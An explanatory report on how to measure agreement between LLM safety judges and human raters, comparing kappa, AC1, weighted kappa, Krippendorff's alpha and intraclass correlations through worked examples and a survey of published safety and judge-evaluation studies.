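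Gwet also tested the statistics in a simulation with a prevalence of 95 percent. When both raters guessed 5 percent of the time, kappa was on average 32 to 39 percent below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1 percent of it. However, the simulated raters guessed by tossing a fair coin and were always right when they didn't guess. AC1 assumes both, so the simulation shows that AC1 works well if those assumptions are true.

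Many LLM judges probably don't fit the assumption that a rater is always right except when guessing at random. Such a rater would make errors at the same rate on unsafe and safe outputs, but the evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* had a far higher error rate on successful jailbreaks than on other responses. The judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested also changed their verdicts in response to a stock apology, which is a systematic error.

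The weakness is easiest to see with judges that don't read the outputs. The next table compares the original judge with one that labels everything safe and one that flags 100 of the 1,000 outputs at random. The random judge would catch five of the 50 unsafe ones on average.

| | Original judge | Labels everything safe | Flags 100 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs caught | 42 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
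| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.07 |

The judge that labels everything safe has the highest AC1 of the three, and the random judge scores nearly as high as the real one. This happens because Gwet's formula gives a lower estimate of chance agreement when labels are lopsided, on the assumption that the raters seldom guessed. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement can't exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify completely at random. It is only 0.05 for the judge that labels everything safe.

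If the coders also called every output safe, AC1 would be a perfect 1. Kappa would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, as it would be for Reis's Oedipus item, where every rating was b. Gwet's simulation needed a small adjustment to handle such cases. For a safety evaluator, the undefined value is a useful warning that the sample can't show whether the judge recognises harm.

Kappa also requires assumptions. *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* (Moss, 2023) shows that AC1 and kappa can both follow from models of guessing. In a simple model for kappa, both raters know the right label for a share *k* of the outputs and guess on the rest, using "safe" and "unsafe" as often as they appear among the outputs they know. Raw agreement is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance agreement, and solving for *k* gives the formula for kappa. Gwet's model differs mainly in how raters guess.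 If an unsure judge tends to choose the more common label, kappa's model is closer to the truth. The labels alone aren't enough to determine which model is right.

AC1 would be easier to defend for another purpose, such as checking whether two coders apply the same rules to material where both labels are common. But on such material, its value is nearly the same as kappa's.

### When is agreement "substantial"?

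Many researchers describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a guide.

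Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" don't suit a statistic that changes with prevalence. The judge's kappa of 0.41 on the 1,000 outputs is barely high enough to be called moderate. Its kappa is substantial on the balanced sample and slight at 1 percent prevalence. A developer could get a better label by adding unsafe outputs to the validation set, without improving the judge.

Using the same words for AC1 makes the problem worse, because the AC1 of 0.88 would be described as "almost perfect" agreement and the kappa for the same labels as "moderate". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that Landis and Koch's scale is inappropriate for AC1. Researchers still use one scale for both. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire in the national Norwegian Tonsil Surgery Register*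 did so and, where the two statistics differed, judged reliability by AC1 and raw agreement.

Content analysts have stricter conventions. Artstein and Poesio trace the best-known ones to Krippendorff, who in 1980 treated values above 0.8 as good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. He was cautious about the lower limit, and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". By these conventions, the judge's agreement is too low on the 1,000 outputs but high enough for tentative conclusions on the balanced sample.

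Stricter limits have the same problem, and none of them reflects what the labels are for. An evaluator can tolerate many false alarms when using the labels to find outputs for people to review, but not when using them to show that a new model is two points safer than the last.

Some researchers report that their kappa is significantly above zero, which a judge could achieve by being slightly better than random. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this test irrelevant because it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement is small enough for the purpose.

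### Two judges with the same kappa

Even a well-chosen statistic can leave out the most important information. Suppose a second judge labels the same 1,000 outputs but identifies only 22 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 28 safe ones.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Jaccard | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 44% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
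| Judged harm rate | 13.7% | 5.0% |

The two judges have nearly identical kappa, Jaccard and F1 scores. But the second judge misses more than half of the harmful outputs, and its harm rate is exactly right only because it happens to make as many false alarms as misses. The first judge would be much better for finding harmful outputs but much worse for estimating how many there are.

The table of four counts is therefore the safest thing to publish. It takes up little space, and readers can use it to calculate every statistic above. They can also calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which an evaluator needs to correct the judged harm rate.

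The counts also show how much evidence supports each error rate. The first judge's specificity is estimated from 950 safe outputs and has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Its sensitivity is estimated from only 50 unsafe outputs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 92 percent.

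## Which statistics suit severity scores and more than two raters?

Weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation suit severity scores because all three fall when one rater scores higher than another. Pearson and rank correlations don't fall in that case, so they are suitable only when just the order of the scores matters. Alpha and the intraclass correlation also work with more than two raters.

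Many safety rubrics score severity, often from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). To get a harm rate, the evaluator picks a cut-off, such as 4, and reports the share of outputs that score at or above it.

### A judge that always scores one point too high

Suppose coders score four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an LLM judge scores the same outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a score of 4 or more counts as unsafe, the coders find one unsafe output and the judge finds two, so the harm rate doubles from 25 to 50 percent. The agreement statistics give very different impressions of this judge:

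| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency, one rater | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.77 |
| Alpha with ordinal distances | 0.73 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa, no weights | −0.23 |

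Pearson's correlation measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of outputs that the raters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Adding one point to all of one rater's scores changes none of these statistics.

Domhoff notes that Hall and Van de Castle warned dream researchers against correlation coefficients. Their own correlations compared only totals, whereas the correlation here compares the same outputs one by one and still does not reveal the problem. The correlations for the dream imagination scale have a similar limitation, since they would be the same if one judge had always scored a point higher.

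Real judges can also get the order partly right and the level badly wrong. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. The experts rated fluency so highly that a judge giving every summary a 5 would have matched them 86 percent of the time. Gemma 3 matched them on 13 percent and Qwen 3.5 on 25 percent. Yet both models' fluency scores, before rounding, had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' (0.25 and 0.30). Across the qualities the judges scored, rank correlation varied little, while alpha ranged from positive to negative. A negative alpha means agreement was worse than chance.

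A high correlation is therefore reasonable as a first filter, but judges that pass it need further testing. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied this filter to 54 LLM judges. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but nine of those failed a test of whether their kappa with the annotators was comparable to the annotators' kappa with one another.

### Giving credit for near misses

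Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements count more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights count disagreement as the distance between the two scores, while quadratic weights square that distance, so a four-point error counts 16 times as much as a one-point error. In the example, every distance is 1, so the observed disagreement is 1 under both. The disagreement expected by chance is the average over every pairing of one of the coders' four scores with one of the judge's four, which is 1.5 for the distances and 3.5 for their squares. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33 with linear weights and 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71 with quadratic weights.

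Researchers use both linear and quadratic weights. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses linear weights, while *MAASAI* (2026), which tests a system for analysing astronomical data, uses quadratic ones. A reader who sees only "weighted kappa = 0.71" can't tell how good the agreement is without knowing which weights were used. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, like the weights in the old dream scales, but here it affects only the agreement figure, not the scores.

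Dream researchers were using weighted kappa by the 1970s. For Gaillard and Phelippeau (1977), in *Analysis of dream contents by scaled and rated measurements*, two judges scored 153 dreams on nine five-point scales. Besides the lenient figures that count near misses as agreement, the study gives stricter ones:

| Scale | Same score | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unreal the dream is | 48% | 89% | 0.55 |
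| Verbal aggression | 81% | 96% | 0.70 |
| Sexual activity | 91% | 98% | 0.54 |

The judges gave the same score for sexual activity almost twice as often as for unreality, but weighted kappa was about the same for both. This is probably because most of the dreams contained no sex, which made it easy to agree on the lowest score.

One weakness of weighted kappa for safety tests is that a disagreement between scores of 1 and 2 counts as much as one between 3 and 4, even though only the second changes the harm rate when the cut-off is 4.

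Alpha with ordinal distances can make this worse. To find the distance between two scores, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, counts the ratings between them, plus half of the ratings at each end, and squares the total. This makes steps between common scores longer than steps between rare ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 ratings, 900 are 1s, 50 are 2s, 20 are 3s, 20 are 4s and 10 are 5s. Before squaring, the distance is 475 from 1 to 2 and 20 from 3 to 4. After squaring, confusing a 1 with a 2 counts over 560 times as much as confusing a 3 with a 4.

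That might suit a scale on which only ranks have meaning, but it works badly for a test meant to find rare, severe outputs. Alpha with interval distances avoids the problem by treating all one-point steps as equal. In the example of the four outputs, the scores are spread out, so the choice hardly matters. Alpha is 0.73 with ordinal distances and 0.71 with interval distances.

### Consistency or absolute agreement

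An intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the outputs. The consistency form ignores a general difference in strictness between raters, while the absolute-agreement form counts it as error. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, give formulas for both. With *n* outputs and *k* raters, they are:

consistency = (*B* − *E*) ÷ (*B* + (*k* − 1)*E*)

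absolute agreement = (*B* − *E*) ÷ (*B* + (*k* − 1)*E* + *k*(*R* − *E*) ÷ *n*)

*B* measures how much the outputs' average scores differ, *R* how much the raters' average scores differ, and *E* whatever variation is left over. For the four outputs:

- The outputs' averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their squared distances from the overall average of 3 add up to 5. Multiplying by two raters and dividing by one less than the number of outputs gives *B* = 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33.
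- The raters' averages are 2.5 and 3.5. Their squared distances from 3 add up to 0.5. Multiplying by four outputs and dividing by one less than the number of raters gives *R* = 2.
- The judge is exactly one point higher every time, so nothing is left over and *E* = 0.

Consistency is therefore 3.33 ÷ 3.33 = 1, and absolute agreement is 3.33 ÷ (3.33 + 1) = 0.77.

Even an absolute agreement of 0.77 seems high for a judge that never gives the right score. It is that high because the outputs' scores vary widely, and a one-point error is small compared with that variation. If the coders had scored the outputs 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the judge 3, 3, 4 and 4, absolute agreement would be 0.40, and the harm rate would be zero by the coders' scores and 50 percent by the judge's. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation depends on which outputs the evaluator includes. Evaluators should also report the average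 difference between judge and coders, here one point, because it is easier to interpret.

A paper can easily report the wrong form by accident. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for models that make charts and other data visualisations, describes its intraclass correlation as a measure of absolute agreement, but the printed formula leaves out the term for differences between raters. This is the consistency formula, and the shifted judge would score a perfect 1 on it.

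According to Shrout and Fleiss, Bartko advised in 1976 that consistency is never a good enough standard for raters. They disagree, because a rater's general strictness can't affect the result if that rater scores everything and the researcher only wants to correlate the scores with something else.

Their argument also applies to an LLM judge that scores every model in a comparison, provided that the evaluator compares average scores. If the judge adds a point to every model's score, the differences between models stay the same. But if a developer replaces the judge between two releases, any difference in strictness between the judges will look like a difference between the models.

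A fixed cut-off also requires absolute agreement, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains for ratings such as attractiveness. A researcher can pick out the ten most attractive faces even if some raters score consistently higher than others, but not every face above a certain score. A harm rate requires absolute agreement because it counts the responses that score above a cut-off.

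### Three or more raters

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to several raters. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each output, averages this over all outputs, and corrects for chance using how often the raters as a group used each label. It counts all disagreements equally, however far apart the scores are. If three raters score an output 1, 1 and 2, one of the three pairs agrees, the same as if they score it 1, 1 and 5.

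This makes it better for unordered labels, such as types of harm, than for severity scores. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, three people scored 39 answers from 0 to 2 for how well the source documents supported them. Alpha with ordinal distances was 0.89 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.85. Weighted kappa compares only two raters at a time, so the researchers calculated it for each pair and averaged the results.

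Krippendorff's worked example shows how alpha handles missing ratings. Four observers rate 12 items, and seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. One item has only one rating, which is dropped because there is nothing to compare it with, and the other 40 ratings are used. The same data give an alpha of 0.74 when the scores are treated as unordered labels, 0.82 with ordinal distances and 0.85 with interval distances, so an evaluator should report the type of distance along with the result.

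With several raters, the evaluator must also decide whether to report reliability for a single rater or for the raters' average. An average is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. Shrout and Fleiss illustrate this with four raters who score six targets. Absolute agreement is 0.29 for a single rater and 0.62 for the average of four, while consistency is 0.71 and 0.91. A researcher could therefore describe the reliability of the same 24 ratings as poor or excellent, depending on which of these four figures they report.

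If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *m* raters is *mr* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). For these four raters, that is 4 × 0.29 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.29) = 0.62. The choice between the single-rater and average figures depends on which score the evaluator will use. If a single judge scores the benchmark, the single-rater figure applies, even if several raters took part in the reliability check. In the four-output example, the average of the coders' and judge's scores would have a reliability of 0.87, but nobody intends to publish that average.

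### Two judges that agree with themselves

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) shows that different kinds of agreement can differ widely. Nine people scored 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2, a very old language model, on a 0–100 scale for quality, not safety. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times with a five-part rubric.

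| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the human average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Spearman correlation with the human average | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Average size of error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus human average, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The nine annotators agreed very closely. The correlation between pairs of annotators averaged 0.967, and the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation was 0.996 for the average of all nine. Applying the formula above in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.965 for a single annotator, which is still very high for scores out of 100. Tiwari doesn't describe the annotators' training, so it is hard to know whether other people would agree as closely.

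LLaMA repeated its own scores more exactly than Qwen did but was further from the human scores on every measure. Its errors were also worse than those of the judge that always adds a point, because it ranked the answers very differently from the annotators. Subtracting 23 points from each of its scores would remove the average difference but leave the correlation at 0.28. LLaMA's correlation with the annotators was only 0.03 in mathematics, compared with 0.59 for factual questions.

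The three runs therefore can't replace three raters. Averaging helps when errors differ between runs, and here the runs almost never differed. Using both models would also help less than if their errors were independent. The models correlated at 0.53 with each other, more than either did with people, which suggests that they shared some errors.

These are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a leading model would be as a judge in late 2026.

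### What happens when five scores become two

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from *IndicSafe*, tests models in four Indian languages. Native speakers and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the severity of 100 answers in each language from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the judge with the native speakers by calculating kappa for these scores, and again after converting them to safe (1 or 2) and unsafe (3 to 5).

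| Language | Kappa, 1 to 5 | Kappa, safe or unsafe | Harm rate, humans | Harm rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.84 | 49% | 54% |
| Bengali | 0.82 | 0.89 | 80% | 88% |
| Marathi | 0.73 | 0.81 | 71% | 78% |
| Punjabi | 0.84 | 1.00 | 68% | 72% |

Kappa rises in every language when the scores are merged into two categories, though the paper's text gives a lower binary kappa for Bengali, 0.84. Merging removes any disagreement between a 1 and a 2, or between a 4 and a 5. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the judge reliably reproduces human decisions about what is unsafe.

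The higher figures don't validate the published harm rates, because the binary kappa measures agreement on which answers scored at least 3, and the harm rates count only scores of 4 and 5. For Punjabi, the kappa of 1.00 means that the judge and the humans never disagreed about which answers scored at least 3, yet their harm rates are four percentage points apart. If both comparisons used the same 100 answers, the judge must have given a 4 or 5 to at least four answers that people scored 3.

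The judge's rate is also higher in all four languages, by four to eight points. With 100 answers per language, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but four gaps in the same direction suggest that the judge is somewhat stricter than people.

### When only the ranking of models matters

Evaluators who don't need accurate scores and only want to know which model is safest should compare the ranking of models based on human scores with the ranking based on the judge's scores. DV-World does this with Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau that allows for ties, and also checks individual scores.

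The check has to use the same measure as the published ranking. Suppose two models each give 100 answers. Coders give the first model 30 scores of 3 and five of 4, and the second model five scores of 3 and ten of 4. All the other scores are 1 or 2. If answers scoring 4 or higher count as harmful, the harm rates are 5 and 10 percent. A judge that adds one point to every score would report 35 and 15 percent, making the safer model look worse. The ranking by average severity would not change.

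Tau is also imprecise when there are few models. Five models make only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent models in one of two identical rankings lowers tau from 1 to 0.8.

Evaluators don't use one standard set of statistics. The 2026 review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists nine commonly reported measures. Three are correlations, which would stay the same if one rater scored every item higher by the same amount. The table below matches the main statistics to the data and the purpose.

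| Data | Purpose | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Severity scores from two raters | Check individual scores | Weighted kappa, with the type of weights |
| Severity scores from three or more raters, or with missing ratings | Check individual scores | Alpha with ordinal distances, or interval distances if most outputs score 1 |
| Unordered labels from three or more raters | Check individual labels | Fleiss' kappa, or alpha if ratings are missing |
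| Scores on a long scale, such as 0 to 100 | Use one rater's scores | Absolute-agreement intraclass correlation for one rater, and the average difference |
| Scores on a long scale from several raters | Use the raters' average | Absolute-agreement intraclass correlation for the average |
| Scores from one rater who scores everything | Correlate them with another measure | Consistency intraclass correlation |
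| Severity scores with a cut-off | Publish a harm rate | The four counts of safe and unsafe labels, at the published cut-off |
| Average scores or harm rates for several models | Rank the models | Kendall's tau-b between the human and judge rankings |

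## How well do LLM judges agree with humans, and humans with each other?

People agree fairly closely about blatant harm and narrow yes-or-no questions, but even experts often disagree about borderline answers. On some safety tests, the best LLM judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. But on answers that another automated judge had flagged, four specialised safety judges did little better than chance.

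### People disagree most about borderline answers

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging it unsafe.

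In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, only the experts saw a problem, and in 4 percent, only the majority did. The harm rate was therefore 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would look much too strict when checked against the crowd.

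Newer studies find that agreement drops on borderline material. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), at least two people independently rated each of 225 prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers had picked prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified. When they merged the scale into safe and harmful, kappa was 0.55. If both labels were equally common, two people would have disagreed on more than one prompt in five. According to the paper, people who disagreed usually chose neighbouring categories, but the two middle categories fall on opposite sides of the line between safe and harmful, so a one-step difference can change the label.

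In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten people decided whether each text broke a stated rule. Their individual answers matched the benchmark's LLM-generated labels 81.6 percent of the time overall, but only 72.6 percent of the time for model responses designed to be borderline. On those responses, two people picked at random might agree as little as 60 percent of the time.

Agreement also depends on the type of harm. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's test in South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and the human coders was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.59 for misinformation and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. With partial credit for near misses, kappa for misinformation rose to 0.71, so many of those disagreements were probably about whether an answer was unsafe or merely ambiguous.

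The coders' backgrounds matter too, but age, sex and ethnicity are only rough measures of them. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier research found that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than their demographic group does. An evaluator who recruits equal numbers of men and women may therefore still end up with coders who think alike. In the paper's own analysis, culture made a difference even in datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

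### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts would agree better. Three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences. They then scored 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems on eight five-point scales, including empathy and the severity of potential harm. The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. The researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor.

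These figures make the disagreement look larger than it was. On average, a score was about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. That is roughly the disagreement when two of them give a 4 and the third gives a 3 (an average distance of 0.44). The correlations are probably low partly because the answers didn't differ much in quality.

Disagreement was greater for answers about suicidal thoughts (0.60 points) than about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.46). This is worrying because mistakes about suicide can be fatal, but the difference is small.

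The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. Expert C rated 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A rated 170 answers a 4, and C rated 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C said they gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

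Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences come from incompatible clinical philosophies, and that better measurement can't resolve them. That may be true of disagreements about which standard is right. But A and C could probably agree on whether an answer mentions being an AI, and on whether it recommends professional help, if these were separate items in the rubric. Hall and Van de Castle similarly got usable categories for settings and emotions by giving up the finer judgments they couldn't agree on. Someone would still have to decide which of the two features makes an answer safe, but readers could find that decision in the rubric.

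It is also unclear how coherent the three philosophies were. The researchers describe C as the strictest on both harm and quality, but they write in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale and in another that a high harm score means more harm. C's harm scores averaged above 4.7. If 5 was the best score, C saw less harm in the answers than the other two.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

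Dataset builders have traditionally treated disagreement as noise and removed it, often by majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, traces the history of the opposing view. Aroyo and Welty argued that people often disagree because an item is ambiguous rather than because someone made a mistake. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Researchers who call themselves perspectivists conclude that datasets should keep coders' different opinions instead of reducing them to one label.

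Disagreement can also help an evaluator find problems. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical safety ratings, notes that widely spread scores may reveal an unclear prompt, a hazard only some experts noticed, or a criterion that specialties interpret differently. Dream researchers learned something similar from the coder who had grown up in Egypt.

But some disagreement is noise. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to tell sincere differences from careless rating and poor task design. The scores alone may not be enough to do this. A rule like theirs, which removed people who gave every conversation the same label, might also remove Expert C, who scored nearly every answer a 2 on one scale but gave a clear reason in the interview.

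*NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a statistical way to separate coder error from real disagreement. The method estimates how reliable each coder is while allowing groups of coders to differ, so a minority's consistent view doesn't automatically count as error. It requires each coder's group as an input, which is a drawback if people's values matter more than their demographics.

An evaluator who keeps every label still has to decide how to combine them into a published harm rate. Suppose ten people label each of 100 answers, and four of the ten call each answer unsafe. The harm rate is zero by majority vote, 40 percent if it is the average share of "unsafe" labels, and 100 percent if one "unsafe" label is enough to count an answer as harmful. A company that wants to know what most users would accept might use the majority vote, while one looking for harms that only some groups notice might count every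 answer that anyone labeled unsafe.

A reader therefore can't interpret a harm rate without knowing whose labels it represents and how the evaluator combined them. Using an LLM judge doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to choose its rubric and the human labels it should match.

### Judging answers to people with psychosis

Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, measured human agreement and judge agreement on the same task. In consultation with psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions about responses to users who describe delusions or hallucinations. The questions include whether the response validates the delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help.

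Two people answered the seven questions for 64 responses and reached a kappa of 0.80. That seems much better than the psychiatrists' agreement, although the statistics aren't directly comparable. Neither rater had clinical training, but the narrower questions probably helped. The researchers had also used three practice cases to find and refine questions with poor agreement.

The two raters then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared three LLM judges with the resulting consensus. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. The majority vote of the three, called a "jury", had a kappa of 0.74.

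Comparing a judge with a human consensus favours the judge, so Gemini's 0.75 is not as close to the humans' 0.80 as it looks. Suppose that two coders and a judge each label 90 percent of answers correctly, with unrelated errors. The two coders will agree with each other 82 percent of the time. If they then discuss their answers and arrive at the correct labels, the judge will match 90 percent of those labels, although it is no more accurate than either coder.

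The overall kappas also pool seven different questions, which can raise them. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 90 percent of responses on one question and 10 percent on another. Two raters who say "yes" at random at those rates, without reading the responses, will have an expected kappa of zero on each question, but 0.64 if the researcher pools the two questions.

The separate results for each question are therefore more informative. The jury's kappa was 0.97 for whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 for whether it embellished the delusion or gave advice in line with it. In one response of the second kind, a Llama model recommended a protective barrier, perhaps a "metaphysical" one, to a user who believed that hostile forces were attacking. The figures are imprecise because there were only 64 responses per question, but a judge this weak on embellishment could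 miss some of the most dangerous responses and still have a respectable overall kappa.

Other safety papers report similar overall figures, sometimes on weaker evidence. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports an average kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and the majority of human annotators. To compare harmfulness scores, however, the researchers converted the judge's scores to rankings, so a judge that scored every answer too high could still have done well.

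*AICompanionBench* (2026), which covers conversations with AI companions, reports a kappa of 0.59 between the combined verdict of six open models and a single annotator. The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' verdicts. The final labels are therefore not an independent check on those models, though they may well be better than the first ones.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

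Norman and colleagues ran a much larger audit, which covers the general quality of answers rather than their safety. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 judge models from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. The answer labeled better is the one human experts preferred in MT-Bench, the objectively correct one in JudgeBench, and the one the benchmark's creators chose in RewardBench.

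On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only a small part of it. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer and tie), and if all three are equally common, raters agree by chance a third of the time. Gemini's kappa would then be

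(0.849 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is the same, a kappa of 0.511 means Gemini matched people on only about 67 percent of all pairs. A safety evaluator could inflate raw agreement in the same way by leaving out every answer that coders found ambiguous.

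On RewardBench, chance agreement explains nearly all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The benchmark has only two labels, which the researchers made equally common, so GPT-5.4's raw agreement of 0.940 should give a kappa of 0.880. The reported value is 0.879.

The judges' rankings also changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three. Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences decide the order. But on JudgeBench, Llama's kappa was 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.88. A judge that predicts people's preferences fairly well can evidently be poor at recognising which answer is correct.

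A high rank on a general leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model will judge safety well. The results may also understate what some models can do, because the researchers suppressed those models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fairer.

### Close to a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic result. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of the answers. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, but its separate counts add up to 6,642.) The team labelled 2,370 answers and paid labellers did the rest. The team manually reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

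The researchers then tested four specialised safety judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Moving the cut-off between safe and unsafe wouldn't have helped much. For one judge and one model, a randomly chosen harmful answer scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack.

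This is far worse than the agreement that most safety papers report, partly because the researchers saved effort by having people label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of these answers, or 22 percent, harmful. This selection leaves out plain refusals, which most judges label correctly.

Suppose a model gives 900 plain refusals and 100 answers that look suspicious. A judge that grades all the refusals and 55 of the suspicious answers correctly is 95.5 percent accurate. It could pass an ordinary validation test while doing little better than chance on the answers that determine the harm rate. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it rated safe.

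The researchers attribute the judges' poor accuracy mainly to differences between the outputs on which developers validate judges and the outputs the judges later score. Their results partly support this, because accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. One judge was right about as few as 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests, but up to 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model. An evaluator who validates a judge on one model's answers therefore can't assume it will be as accurate on another's. But the direct requests contained no attack, so distortion from attacks can't explain the poor accuracy on answers to them. The selection of suspicious answers probably explains much of it.

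In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms. Evaluators commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts, which favours attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers.

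All four judges date from 2024, and the best general models of late 2026 may do much better on the same answers.

### When judges agree with each other

Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 85 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 94 percent of the time. In practice, their errors often overlap. Reese and colleagues' jury did no better than its best member. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge assessed 54 percent of all answers correctly, but only 17 percent of those the other three got wrong. For some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels.

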